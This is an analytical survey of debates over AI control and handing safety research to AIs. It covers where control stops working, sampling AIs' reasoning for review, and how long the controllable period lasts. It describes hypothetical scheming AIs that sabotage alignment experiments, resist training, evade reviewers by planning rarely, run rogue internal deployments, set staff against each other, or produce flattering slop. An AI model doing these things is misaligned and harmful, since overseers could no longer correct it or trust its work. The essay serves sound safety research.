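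Greenblatt and Stastny think a company should first hand off to AIs that think no better than top human experts, however fast they work and however many copies there are. Such AIs would be somewhat more capable than the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone in the AI 2027 scenario. They suggest that these AIs might run more than 30 times as fast as humans, so progress could be very quick even if no AI had ideas beyond human reach.

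They have several reasons for preferring weaker AIs:

- Smarter AIs are more likely to be schemers, and schemers that nobody detects.
- Humans can more easily check a weaker AI's work during training, so it is easier to teach the AI to do hard tasks honestly.
- Control is more likely to hold during training and in the period just before handoff.
- A weaker AI is less dangerous if somebody steals it or uses it to seize power.

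One objection is that smarter AIs would do the work faster. Greenblatt and Stastny reply that humans will already have spent at least a few months preparing for handoff, so it hardly matters whether the AIs then work 20 or 500 times as fast as humans. For example, suppose the preparation takes three months and leaves work that would take humans 20 months. AIs working 20 times as fast would finish it in one month, for a total of four months. At 500 times as fast, they would need about a day, for a total of just over three months.

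This reply works less well if a lot of work remains. Work that would take humans 25 years would take 15 months with a 20x speedup and less than three weeks with a 500x speedup. But the first AIs don't have to finish it themselves. They can run in many copies and decide whether to build smarter successors and hand the work to them. They think fast enough to give that decision the equivalent of years of human thought.

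Greenblatt and Stastny hope that if an AI starts out good enough, each generation will make the next one wiser and more aligned. They call this a "Basin of Good Deference". They are fairly confident that something like it exists, but unsure how hard it is to get into.

Greenblatt and Stastny don't think the first AIs need better judgement than thoughtful human experts, even though such experts disagree a great deal about AI risk. Some disagreements will disappear as evidence comes in, and with so much labour available the AIs can pursue several approaches at once. They accept that poor judgement on difficult questions might make progress five times slower. At a 30x speedup, that would reduce a month's progress from 30 months' worth of work to six.

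Greenblatt and Stastny want the AIs to remain open to correction and shutdown, and to leave decisions about humanity's long-term future to humans, so handing off in this sense doesn't mean making AIs the permanent rulers of the world. In late 2026, people were also arguing about the broader idea, under the name "handoverism". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes it, but the only better alternative he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive denied that he or the company supports handover, but thinks Amodei's writing suggests otherwise.

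### How much work is there to do?

The case for early handoff depends on how much work the company must do before its lead runs out. An outside summary of Greenblatt's argument, also from 2026, gives an illustrative example in which a reckless rival is three months away from runaway AI progress. To deal with this, the responsible company has to build extremely powerful AIs safely, which might require breakthroughs in machine learning and philosophy that would take humans 25 to 125 years.

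To do 25 to 125 years of work in three months, the company has to work 100 to 500 times as fast as humans would. The summary suggests that work under careful oversight might reach 10x but not 100x. At 10x, three months yields 2.5 years of work, or 2% to 10% of what the company needs. To finish under oversight, it would need a lead of 2.5 to 12.5 years.

By the summary's estimate, AIs without oversight could reach between 1,500x and 3,000x, which is three to six times the 500x the company needs for the largest workload. The AIs think 50 times as fast as humans, which by itself gives only 12.5 years of work in three months. Having 100,000 of them instead of 1,000 humans multiplies that by another 10 to 20, and working around the clock triples it.

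That leaves some room for error. If working around the clock is already part of the 50x, the total is still 500x to 1,000x. The estimate for extra workers is also fairly cautious, since it assumes that 100 times as many workers produce only 10 to 20 times as much. But the calculation leaves out the time experiments take to run, and conceptual problems may be hard to divide among 100,000 workers. If the extra copies contributed nothing, the total would be 150x, which is enough for the smaller workload but not the larger one.

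The 10x for overseen work is also a guess, though not an obviously pessimistic one. By the roadmap's formula, safety research reaches 10x when AI R&D reaches about 46x, which is around the middle of the guesses for Min-H.

The estimate of the workload is much weaker. According to the summary, the 100x to 500x range isn't based on anything in particular, and the required speedup might be only 10x. At 10x, the job would take humans 2.5 years instead of 25 or more, and a company with a three-month lead might be able to do all of it under oversight. The length of the lead matters just as much, as the next table shows.

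| Work needed, in human years | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 30x | 10x | 2.5x |
| 25 | 300x | 100x | 25x |
| 125 | 1,500x | 500x | 125x |

If overseen work can't go faster than 10x, control is enough only if the workload is the smallest one and the lead is at least three months. The table also makes the task look slightly too easy, because its figures are based on the company using its whole lead for this work, when some of it will go to further training and to testing whether the AIs are schemers.

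But the company's lead isn't fixed. Humans and AIs can both try to gain time, for example by developing ways to verify an international agreement or by persuading governments to slow down the rival. Each doubling of the lead halves the speedup the company needs. A company that thinks it can gain a year or two has a much weaker case for handing off now.

### Giving up protection against scheming

After a full handoff, nothing is left to stop an AI that turns out to be a schemer. Under Greenblatt and Stastny's definition of full deference, humans no longer have control, and "we'd be in trouble" if the AI is seriously misaligned.

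Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that the most plausible story of an AI takeover is that humans give the AIs everything they need. In his account, the AIs do nothing aggressive. They supply cures for diseases and other benefits while sabotaging alignment experiments, and people are delighted that AI has gone so well. A company that hands off its safety research to scheming AIs gives them the opportunity they would otherwise have to create for themselves.

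Greenblatt and Stastny mostly set this problem aside. They assume that the company has dealt with scheming by other means before it hands off the work, and discuss how to make the AIs wise and competent enough to do it. They acknowledge that this leaves out a lot, because they think most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months of lead time comes from scheming. The roadmap's main plan for ruling out scheming is to study AIs that resemble schemers and find out which countermeasures work on them, but the results might not carry over to a real schemer.

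Their more direct reply is that handing off early makes scheming less likely. Shlegeris's 2024 guesses of the probability of scheming fit this view, rising from 35% for AIs that make top experts obsolete to 55% for far more capable ones. But nobody knows whether more capable AIs are more likely to scheme. If scheming comes mostly from badly designed training tasks, a smarter AI that learns from fewer examples might be less likely to scheme, because its developers could prepare each example more carefully.

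Even a 35% chance of scheming would be far too high for a handoff, so the decision would depend heavily on testing. Greenblatt and Stastny give 95% as an example of a reasonably high level of assurance. To reduce the chance of scheming from 35% to 5%, a company would need a set of tests that an honest AI always passes and a schemer passes less than 10% of the time. Schemers try to pass such tests, and weaker schemers are presumably worse at it, which is another reason to hand off early.

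Greenblatt and Stastny still say that deferring to AIs in a rush poses huge risks, and that they would much rather have more time. But they argue that a company about to lose its lead has to compare deferring with the alternative, which may be that a less careful rival builds a more capable AI and trusts it with even less testing. If little enough time is left, they say, deferring even to AIs that are probably scheming could make sense as a last resort.

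This comparison depends on how accurately the company judges its rivals. A company that overestimates the threat could hand control to a scheming AI when it still had time to keep testing, or when governments were about to step in. Handing off early also removes the chance that something else would have helped in the meantime, such as an agreement between companies or a rival's failure. A handoff that goes wrong in the first month is therefore worse than one that goes wrong in the sixth.

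## Who puts the limit lower, and who puts it higher?

Greenblatt came closest to naming a level in October 2024, in an online discussion started by the alignment researcher Mark Xu. He listed three kinds of AI that he wanted people to be able to use safely:

- AIs about as smart as a decent software engineer, which could speed up R&D by 10x
- AIs that beat top human scientists at nearly everything, mostly through speed and knowledge and not through being cleverer
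- AIs slightly smarter than any human.

He thought control would probably be breaking down by the time AIs were slightly smarter than any human, unless control turned out to be quite easy or a company did it very well. This limit is a little above top-human-expert-dominating AI. Some critics expect control to fail earlier, and others think most of the danger lies elsewhere. At the far end, one well-known essay argues that there is no limit.

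### Long tasks and unwilling AIs

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expects trouble with AIs at about human level. He and Greenblatt debated this in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* (2024). Neither gave the limit as a multiple of research speed. They disagreed mostly about whether a company could get long pieces of work out of a schemer that was human-level or slightly better.

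In one hypothetical case, a future model first learns to predict text, then practises a huge variety of tasks by trial and error. It does much of its thinking in a form people can't read. A company wants it to run machine-learning experiments for safety research, but the model has its own aims and no interest in the experiments.

Habryka thought the company could use this last stage of training to adjust the model's behaviour a little but not to change its aims, because it would have less than a thousandth as much data as for the earlier stages. He also thought a model that could think for hours before answering would work out how the training was meant to change it, and could avoid being changed. He said he would have no trouble doing this in the model's position.

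Greenblatt replied that the model would already know how to do the work, so training would only have to redirect it. Greenblatt compared this to changing a pointer in a computer program from the model's own goals to the company's task, and guessed that it would take something like 32 bits of information rather than 1,000. Thirty-two bits can pick one possibility out of about 4.3 billion, but that is little information by the standards of machine learning. The company could also train the model on short pieces of a task, where holding back is harder for the model, and then join the pieces.

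He was about 70% confident that this basically works, even for schemers that reason at length without writing anything down, if the company has around 10,000 similar tasks to train on. Habryka was much more pessimistic but gave no figure.

Ten thousand week-long tasks amount to about 200 years of work. A company might collect that many programming projects, but it would probably struggle to find 10,000 comparable problems in alignment theory, so Greenblatt's 7 out of 10 applies to a fairly favourable case. He also stressed that he was only talking about getting work that looks good, which may not actually be good.

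Another reason Habryka expected control to fail early was that schemers would try to make the people around them think less clearly. For example, an AI might set a company's staff against each other by complaining that testing violated its privacy or dignity. Habryka didn't think it would have to be very smart to do this. Greenblatt thought an AI with roughly human powers of persuasion would struggle to keep this up if people were looking for it. He suggested testing staff constantly, perhaps in 1% of their dealings with AIs, by showing them things they ought to report. He expected the technical side to be fairly straightforward and the institutional side to be hard.

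Habryka worries about how people will use control even if it works at this level. More capable AIs do more useful work, so people who rely on control will always have a reason to scale up a bit further. In the discussion on Xu's page, he wrote that the difficult part is figuring out how to use controlled AIs to get a global moratorium or unprecedented progress on alignment, and that he mostly saw people come up with commercial applications. Greenblatt agreed in the dialogue that there should be a plan for what to do with smarter systems.

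### An engineer with thirty times as long to think

A commenter on Greenblatt and Shlegeris's 2024 case for AI control thought that control could fail even against an AI no cleverer than a human engineer. If the AI runs 30 times as fast as a person, it does three months of thinking in three days. It might then produce plans that are superhuman in effect, although each step is within a good engineer's ability. Monitoring its written reasoning might not help much, because the reasoning could run to thousands of pages of rambling technical notes, and a weak trusted model might not be able to tell safety research from attack planning.

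The authors' answer depends on whether the AI has to write its thoughts down. If it doesn't, they would try to limit how long it can think between pieces of readable text. If it does, people can read a random sample of the reasoning.

In their example, a company wants a 30x speedup and reviews 1% of the AI's reasoning. For every hour a person works, the AI does 30 hours' worth of work, and 1% of that is 18 minutes' worth. The reviewer can therefore spend just over three hours on each hour's worth of work they review and still keep up, which sounds manageable.

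Random review is good at catching an AI that plans often. If an AI plans in 500 separately sampled pieces of reasoning, the chance that reviewers miss all of them is below 1%, but with only 10 pieces it is about 90%. The authors acknowledged that an AI could avoid detection by planning rarely, but argued that it would then struggle to think carefully, watch for the right opportunity or coordinate with other copies.

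With more AIs, the reviewers soon run out of time. In the company that Shlegeris imagined for 2028, AIs do 1,600 times as much thinking as the human researchers. To review one percent of that, each researcher would have to check the equivalent of 16 hours of human work every hour, even if they all did nothing else. The reply is convincing for a 30x speedup from a modest amount of AI labour, but much less so for a company with 100,000 fast copies.

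Another commenter raised a related problem. When a company changes quickly, some of its software and safety measures will be less than three months old. An AI that does three months' worth of thinking about them will have thought about them for longer than any human has, including the people who test the defences. The authors called this a serious concern. They hoped to use measures general enough to work in untested situations, and to run evaluations on a range of possible future situations in advance. They said control alone doesn't make things clearly fine, but that with a large effort it would probably reduce the risk substantially.

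### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre of the non-profit Future of Life Institute goes further than any of these commenters. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) writes that many aspects of managing AI become "incredibly difficult or intractable as human intelligence is breached". He comes no closer than this to naming a level. His claim covers managing AI in general, including its effects on jobs and war, so it isn't quite an estimate of where control measures fail.

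He illustrates the argument about control in *Control Inversion* (2025) with a chief executive who experiences time at 1/50th the speed of a rapidly growing company. While this CEO sleeps for eight hours, the staff live through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. An hour-long meeting takes more than a working week for the company. By the end of the CEO's first year, the company has had 50 years to grow, change its methods and develop interests of its own. The CEO is still formally in charge but can take in only a tiny part of what happens.

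Aguirre gives three arguments that people could not control a superintelligence. First, control is adversarial, so people would be opposing something faster and more strategic than they are. Second, even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think so much faster and more deeply than people that control would be impossible or meaningless. Third, competition pushes companies to delegate more and more and to cut back on safeguards.

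All three are about superintelligence, which control's proponents agree they couldn't control. Aguirre's limit is lower in practice because he also expects AI to go from human level to superintelligence much faster than people commonly assume. His argument gives less reason to think control would fail against an AI only about as good as top experts, if developers stopped there.

Aguirre also asks for more than control's proponents do. He says "meaningful human control" requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Greenblatt and Shlegeris require only that the AI can't cause a catastrophe. The slow CEO might fail Aguirre's test within a week, because nobody could explain to them what the company was doing, even though its security department could still stop any employee from doing something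 terrible.

The comparison leaves out two safeguards a real AI company would have. First, trusted AIs, though less capable, can run as fast as the AIs they watch, so not all the overseers are slow. Second, the company can make its AIs wait until people have understood their work. The CEO can then stay in charge by giving up most of the AIs' speed, at least until a competitor chooses not to slow its own AIs down.

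Aguirre also treats capability as having several dimensions, so he doesn't set a single limit. In *Keep the Future Human*, the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. AI tools that lack one of these can be extremely capable and still be controllable. He therefore advises against building systems that combine all three. He thinks handing over to an aligned AI would not solve the problem, because people would no longer be in control.

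### Does research ability behave like Go?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, thinks AI won't stay near human level for long. Its essay *The Problem* (2025) uses the board game Go as an example. Once programs could play at all, they vastly outstripped people "very soon afterwards".

Readers objected to the essay's phrase "very soon". One defender of its basic point conceded that Go programs could play in some sense by 2009 but that none was vastly better than any human until AlphaGo Zero in 2017, about eight years later. Chess took longer. The defender thought it mattered more that people forget how much room there is above human ability.

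But only the later part of this period matters for control. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, beat that version by 100 games to 0. Programs went from the level of the best humans to a level where those humans had no chance in less than two years, so Go is a better example for MIRI than it seems from the eight-year figure.

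Go is unusually easy to practise, however. A program can play against itself millions of times, every game has an undisputed winner, and nothing outside the computer slows it down. Only some research is like this. A computer can check a formal proof or run tests on software, so an AI can practise such work in much the same way. Other research requires experiments that take days and use a lot of chips. For conceptual work on alignment, perhaps nobody can reliably tell which of two answers is better.

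The best AIs can already handle much longer software tasks when the results are easy to check than when they are hard to check. If this continues, AI progress on some research skills will resemble its progress in Go, while other skills will lag far behind.

That could be bad for control, because hacking is among the easiest skills to practise (an attack either works or it doesn't), while the safety research that control is supposed to make time for is among the hardest. An AI might far surpass the best humans at hacking while still producing mediocre safety research. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect dangerous skills to rise roughly in step with general ability, but the Go example is a reason to doubt this for skills with a clear score.

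A critic of MIRI's wider argument pointed out that even hacking has several levels above a single expert. An AI might first match a top expert, then a top team, and then the best any government can do, and defenders would be using AI too. The critic didn't believe a safety technique would work one day and fail completely after a single large training run.

### Is the gap too narrow to bother with?

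Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, sees control as useful only between the point where an AI is smart enough to cause trouble and the point where it is too smart to control. He doubts that control will add much if these points are close together. Emmett Shear argued that control means facing an ever more powerful enemy, and that "you just lose eventually" if the process continues.

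One answer to Shear was that the upper end of the gap can be raised. Making a company's servers 10% more secure might mean an AI needs 1% more intelligence to escape, and thousands of people can each make a similar contribution. The AIs can also help by finding security holes and eventually by writing provably secure software. The percentages were only illustrative, and nobody has measured how much a given safeguard raises the limit.

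Xu made a simpler point using the example of a hedge fund that tries to stop employees from stealing its trading strategies. If the fund interviewed people carefully and made the office a pleasant place to work, but let employees take the strategies home on a USB stick, other funds would think its managers were idiots. This is a good reason to have control measures as well as alignment, though it doesn't resolve Leike's doubt about how much control measures add once AIs are much smarter than any employee.

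### Flawed research that looks good

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, mostly leaves the limit where control's proponents put it. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he accepts that there will be an early stage with AIs of roughly human ability. He says many researchers put the chance of doom at 2–20% because that is how likely they think such AIs are to scheme successfully, and he finds this range sensible for that danger. But he thinks most of the risk comes later, from superintelligence.

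In the story he considers most typical, a company asks its early AIs how to align a superintelligence. The AIs produce "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but isn't. The researchers have little experience with the problem and can't test the proposed solution without building a superintelligence. They conclude that the problem is solved, the company goes ahead, and nobody notices the mistake until it is too late.

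This failure can happen without any scheming. The AI may flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas, or the company may implement a good solution in a simplified form that no longer works. A test for scheming may correctly find none, but that doesn't show that the AI's research is right. Wentworth argues that adding more generations of AI between the early ones and superintelligence doesn't help, because each generation then has to get the next one to do good alignment research as well as keep it from killing anyone.

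Wentworth said that an AI could make real, surprising breakthroughs in fields like physics or biology, where people can check the results, and still produce slop about alignment. He was replying to a reader who suggested that such an AI would obviously be capable of more than slop. Where checking is hard, the people who score an AI's answers have predictable biases, and training rewards answers that appeal to those biases.

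The reader then suggested that an AI as good at alignment research as a human would at least know when it was producing slop. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that a language model that can imitate an excellent researcher can also imitate a mediocre one, and that while doing so it has no particular reason to think about what the excellent one would have written.

The overselling that Greenblatt described in April 2026 fits this account quite well, since an AI can do that without plotting anything.

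Shlegeris called Wentworth's post a reasonable account of the main limitations of control, but it didn't convince him that less than about 20% of safety research should go to control. He thought it was robustly good to stop early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research. He also counted getting useful research out of schemers as part of control, though he admitted that most work so far had been on preventing sudden catastrophes. The slop problem presumably gets worse if an AI deliberately tries to make its research misleading.

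Another commenter tried to settle the matter with made-up numbers. The commenter assumed that the risk was 10% at the early stage and 99% at the later one, and that spending a billion dollars on either stage would roughly halve the odds of disaster there.

| Extra spending | Survive early stage | Survive later stage | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| $1 billion on control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
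| $1 billion on alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.80% |

The commenter concluded that both are well worth funding and that the comparison is not an argument against control research. But on these numbers, alignment spending does 18 times as much good, which is close to Wentworth's argument. If the later risk were 50% instead of 99%, alignment spending would still do more good, raising the chance of surviving both stages from 45% to 60%, while control spending would raise it to only 47.5%. The two would do equal good only if the later stage were no more dangerous than the early one.

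The model assumes that control does nothing for the later stage. Proponents of control deny this, because they want controlled AIs to do the research that makes the later stage safer. If the money for control also raised the chance of surviving the later stage from 1% to 1.5%, the chance of surviving both stages would be about 1.4%, and nearly all of the gain would come from the improvement in the later stage. So the disagreement is about whether people can get good alignment research from AIs they don't trust.

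Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in the discussion on Xu's page that people mostly can't rely on unaligned AIs for alignment research. He said parts of alignment are philosophically confusing and hard to check, and people would have no good reason to trust an unaligned AI's work on them. Companies would then keep using AIs to control stronger ones, and the situation would become more fragile. Greenblatt replied that a lot of helpful work doesn't depend on such questions, and that people may only need to check a small part of what the AIs produce. He thought huge amounts of fairly ordinary experimental work might cut the risk of a bad handoff to a quarter, even if it never gave people real confidence.

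Several people replied to Wentworth that the early AIs only need to help people build successors that are at least as trustworthy as human researchers and capable enough to replace them. They said this should be a good deal easier than solving the alignment of superintelligence. One person who had been sceptical said that this "makes things much better", but was still nervous about some of the ways people might come to trust such AIs.

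### Many copies of John von Neumann

The discussion of Wentworth's post also included a rough estimate of how capable an AI could be and still be controlled. A participant who had talked to Wentworth at a workshop distinguished between weak general AI, AI about as smart as the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, and overwhelming superintelligence. The participant expected control to be harder at von Neumann's level but still possible, particularly if people are careful about how many such AIs they run and what they ask of them.

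Shlegeris went further and thought known control techniques would "drastically reduce the risk" from AIs at von Neumann's level, especially if the company used AIs of the same level in its control evaluations. He had also written that control probably reduces risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, "whatever that means". Although this sounds more optimistic than Greenblatt's estimate from three months earlier, the two are compatible because a large reduction in risk may still not be enough.

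Shlegeris's example was a question with a numerical answer that would take a person eight hours to work out. He expected that even von Neumann would find it hard to lie consistently about the answer if people asked for his reasoning and checked it in more than one way. Wentworth replied that the lie could be a natural mistake that human experts also make, in which case the answers would be consistent but wrong. He thought that solving this problem would take more than asking twice, though he didn't claim it would be very hard.

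Shlegeris said Wentworth's view seemed to imply that it doesn't matter whether huge numbers of von Neumann-level AIs are scheming, "which seems crazy to me". Wentworth replied that he instead had in mind that the AIs that matter most might come before there are huge numbers of such minds, that reading their written reasoning might be enough, or that they might not scheme successfully because they don't fully cooperate. He thought it much more likely that one of these was true than that the standard story about scheming was. The second possibility looks weaker now that OpenAI has reported a large drop in how useful Astra's written reasoning is to monitors.

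Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two had found their real disagreement without debating it. He expects scheming by early AIs to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

### If every generation helps with the next

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope seem to put the limit higher than anyone else. They argue that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, and that this can apparently continue indefinitely, "even to very high levels of capability".

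Belrose and Pope, however, count training as a form of control, by which they mean changing how an AI learns in order to influence what it does later. They compare this to parents and schools teaching children how to behave, but think developers can do it far more precisely with an AI because they can see and change everything inside it. If this works, the AI ends up with the values its developers wanted, which Greenblatt and Shlegeris would call alignment. Their estimates are about AIs for which alignment has failed.

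People can therefore trust an AI that is controllable in Belrose and Pope's sense to help with its successor, but an AI that is controlled in Redwood Research's sense might sabotage its successor if it got the chance. Someone could agree fully with *AI is easy to control* and still think that control measures would be useless against a scheming AI slightly smarter than any human.

*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* makes the main counterargument, that the process only works up to a certain capability level. Above that level, people would need an already superhuman system to design and oversee a superhuman one safely. Today's AIs can help oversee AIs of about the same ability, but people who worry about superintelligence expected this too, so it is weak evidence about what happens later. A commenter on the original essay couldn't tell whether Belrose and Pope meant AIs not much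 smarter than the smartest humans, but was also very optimistic about staying safe at that level.

"Indefinitely" is also a strong claim for a process with many steps. If each generation had an independent 95% chance of making the next one trustworthy, the chance of getting through ten generations would be about 60%. At 99%, it would be about 90%. For the process to continue indefinitely, each step would have to be safer than the one before, or people would have to be able to notice a failure and go back.

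Greenblatt and Stastny's "Basin of Good Deference" is a similar hope, but they expect the process to begin only after people have built a trustworthy AI, and they want control to keep people safe until then.

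## How long would the controllable period last, and what can control do after it?

In their 2024 case for control, written for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Shlegeris worried that AIs might be both useful and controllable only briefly. If a company improves its AIs as fast as it can, they thought the gap between the first transformatively useful AI and the first uncontrollable one was reasonably likely to be too short, such as six months or a year. If developers hold back, they thought the gap could plausibly last at least several years, which might be enough.

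The capability limit is the same in both cases, so the length of the controllable period is partly a choice. Because people can test whether they have control, the two expected that refusing to build uncontrollable AIs would be a somewhat clearer line than some other safety standards.

Holding back works only until a less careful developer catches up. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected that, by default, one to three years would pass between a few leading developers reaching transformatively useful AI and other developers creating a large risk of their own. The 2026 alignment roadmap plans for a shorter lead of 1 to 12 months, but this is one company's lead over its rivals rather than a group's lead over everyone else.

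Controlled AIs could also help increase a lead by assessing risks in a way that outsiders can follow, helping governments enforce their policies, and designing better methods of tracking chips. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought political support would be only somewhat harder to turn into delay than into money or computing power.

A company that wants to slow down also needs good security. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano wants AI companies to pause further work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during runaway progress, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

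### Thirty years of research and three months of setup

Greenblatt and Shlegeris argued that preparation time limits how much sooner a company that is short of time could finish the research by building a much stronger AI. Greenblatt and Stastny later developed this argument in discussing handoff.

In their example, a company needs three months to set up control and other safety measures. It also has to do research that would take 30 years without AI and would make all earlier human work obsolete. The total time is

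```
total time  =  setup time  +  30 years / research speed-up
```

An AI that speeds up R&D by 30x finishes the research in a year, so with three months of setup the company needs 15 months in total. At 3,000x, the research takes about four days, but setup still takes three months. Making the AI's research 100 times faster therefore cuts the total time by less than a factor of five, and the faster AI may be much more dangerous.

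This depends on how long setup takes. The next table varies it.

| Setup time | Total at 30x | Total at 3,000x | Stronger AI finishes sooner by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 4 days | 100 |
| 1 week | 12.2 months | 11 days | 35 |
| 3 months | 15 months | 3.1 months | 4.8 |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12.1 months | 2 |

A company could shorten the setup by building most of its safety measures in advance, with help from weaker AIs. That would mostly remove the bottleneck and make the stronger AI look much more attractive.

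But the stronger AI saves just under 12 months however long the setup takes, even though a longer setup makes that a smaller share of the total. If a reckless rival is six months behind, the weaker AI's 15 months is too slow and the stronger AI's three months is fast enough, so the example doesn't show that a company in that position should stay with the weaker AI. The example is a better argument against going from 300x to 3,000x, which would save only about a month, because training and testing the 3,000x AI could easily take longer than that.

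Assuming that both AIs need the same setup also favors the stronger one, because measures that can control a 30x AI may not control a 3,000x AI. If the stronger AI needed nearly 15 months of preparation, the company would gain nothing by using it. If it were too capable to control, no amount of preparation would be enough.

### If better software alone is enough

A company also has to repeat the setup for each new generation of AI, which needs new tests and often new measures. This becomes a serious problem if AIs improve very quickly. In a "software intelligence explosion", AIs find better algorithms, which make better AIs, which find still better algorithms. Capability could then rise enormously within months or even weeks without any new chips.

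Some people doubt that control could keep working through this, because much of it assumes that an AI needs more computing power to become more dangerous. For example, control measures try to prevent a "rogue internal deployment", where an AI runs copies of itself on the company's own chips without anyone monitoring them. If software became 1,000 times as efficient, a rogue deployment on 0.1% of the company's chips could do as much as the whole company could before, and security that had reliably prevented large thefts of computing power would no longer be enough.

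One view is that control was meant only for getting useful work out of early powerful AIs. Even during an intelligence explosion, safety research would also speed up, and the leading company could move some of its computing power to it from capabilities research.

Another answer is that an intelligence explosion happens only if somebody decides to have one. A better training method doesn't make any AI smarter until somebody uses it to train one, and a company that controls its current AI can choose not to. An AI that tried to improve itself against the company's wishes would need hours, weeks or months, during which the company would be trying to shut it down.

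I think that correctly describes how control and fast progress fit together, but it makes safety depend as much on the company's managers as on its security.

 

Each discovery makes it cheaper to train a dangerous AI, both for this company and for any rival that learns of the discovery. Some improvements need no new training. For example, if engineers find a cheaper way to run the existing model, the company can run more copies the same day.

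People disagree about how fast such an explosion would be. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt and the host, Dwarkesh Patel, debate whether tens of billions of superintelligences could follow within about a year of human-level AI. Patel had previously been sceptical, expecting shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to slow progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that the most extreme kind of growth, which heads towards infinity at a fixed date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

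The same work stresses the "generation time", which is how long it takes for better AI to improve research and for that research to produce better AI. This matters for control because it limits how long people have to test one AI before the next arrives.

### What a year of automated research might produce

Greenblatt quantified the fast case in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a 2025 post that he describes as more speculative than usual. His median guess is that effective compute would grow a millionfold (six tenfold increases) in the first year after AIs fully automate AI research inside a company that goes as fast as possible. He considers this equal to about five years of AI progress at the ordinary rate.

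He guesses that each tenfold gain could give three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) more ability. An SD measures how much ability varies among people in a profession. In a profession of two million people, someone 1 SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone 3 SDs above ranks about 2,700th, and someone 5 SDs above would be slightly better than the best person in the field.

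The first and last rows of the next table are Greenblatt's. The middle row applies his rates to four gains.

| Tenfold gains | Copies | Speed compared with a human | Equivalent number of workers | Ability compared with the best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 50x | 1 million | 0.5 to 1 SD below |
| 4 | 1.6 million | 120x | 200 million | about 4 SDs above |
| 6 | 20 million | 200x | 4 billion | about 6 SDs above |

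The AIs in the last row would be 11 SDs above the median professional. The best of two million professionals is about 5 SDs above the median, so these AIs would exceed that person by about 6 SDs. Greenblatt thinks human ability probably reaches its limit 7 to 9 SDs above the median.

A little evidence supports the figure of 1.2 SDs per gain. GPT-4 scored about 1 SD higher than GPT-3.5 on exams that people also take, ranging from 0.5 SD on the SAT to 1.4 SDs on the verbal part of the GRE. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5. OpenAI's later reasoning models also improved by about 1 SD at a time on programming contests.

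Other comparisons suggest faster gains. The relationship between brain size and IQ gives perhaps 2 to 6 SDs per tenfold increase, and AlphaGo Zero's training gives 2 to 4. If the true figure were 3, AIs would cross the same range of ability in less than half the time. But extra ability may stop helping much in some fields soon after AIs pass the best humans.

### From SDs to months

Greenblatt thinks fairly ordinary methods would probably fail to control the AIs in the last row if trusted AIs were not much better than the best models of mid-2025. He thinks AIs 4 SDs above the human range "might just barely be controllable", but only with tight limits on their speed and number and a lot of human auditing.

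The company in the middle row therefore couldn't use anything like 200 million workers' worth of AI labour. It would have to build in delays to give people time to respond. In fields where each step builds on a long chain of earlier ones, people couldn't keep up unless they deliberately slowed the work.

Greenblatt doesn't convert these levels into dates, but his figures allow a rough conversion. At six gains a year, AIs would take about two months to make the one gain needed to become slightly smarter than any human, the level at which he expected, in 2024, that control would be breaking down. They would take about eight months to make the four gains needed to reach 4 SDs above. At the ordinary rate of progress, which he puts at about 1.2 gains a year, both would take five times as long.

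| Pace after full automation | Slightly smarter than any human | 4 SDs above the best human |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as possible | 2 months | 8 months |
| Ordinary rate of progress | 10 months | 3 years 4 months |

These times fit the 2024 guesses fairly well, even though Greenblatt and Shlegeris made those guesses without this calculation. But the times start from full automation, and AIs would probably be transformatively useful before then, which makes the whole useful period longer. If most of the year's progress came in the last few months, control would also last longer and then fail more abruptly.

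The fast pace leaves very little time to prepare. If a company took three months to get its measures ready for a new AI, AIs would improve by another 1.8 SDs in that time.

### Control that works only some of the time

Control can stop being sufficient long before it stops being useful. It is insufficient once the remaining risk is higher than people should accept, but it is still useful as long as it reduces that risk enough to justify the effort and resources it takes.

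For AIs 6 SDs above the human range, Greenblatt considers a company that goes as fast as possible and has little will to control its AIs, but has extensive security against human attackers. He gives it perhaps a 10–20% chance of avoiding egregious security failures, such as a rogue deployment that takes over a substantial share of the company's computing power. That chance is too low for the security to count as sufficient, but the security is still very valuable if the company would almost certainly fail without it.

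The figure covers only security failures. An AI could stay inside the company's systems and still sabotage its alignment research, so the chance that everything goes well would be lower. Greenblatt expected better results from a company that used good control techniques, made large sacrifices and kept its AIs somewhat weaker. He called the prospects for controlling substantially superhuman AIs "limited". Redwood Research's 2025 post on the subject is titled *Jankily controlling superintelligence*, where "janky" means roughly improvised and unreliable.

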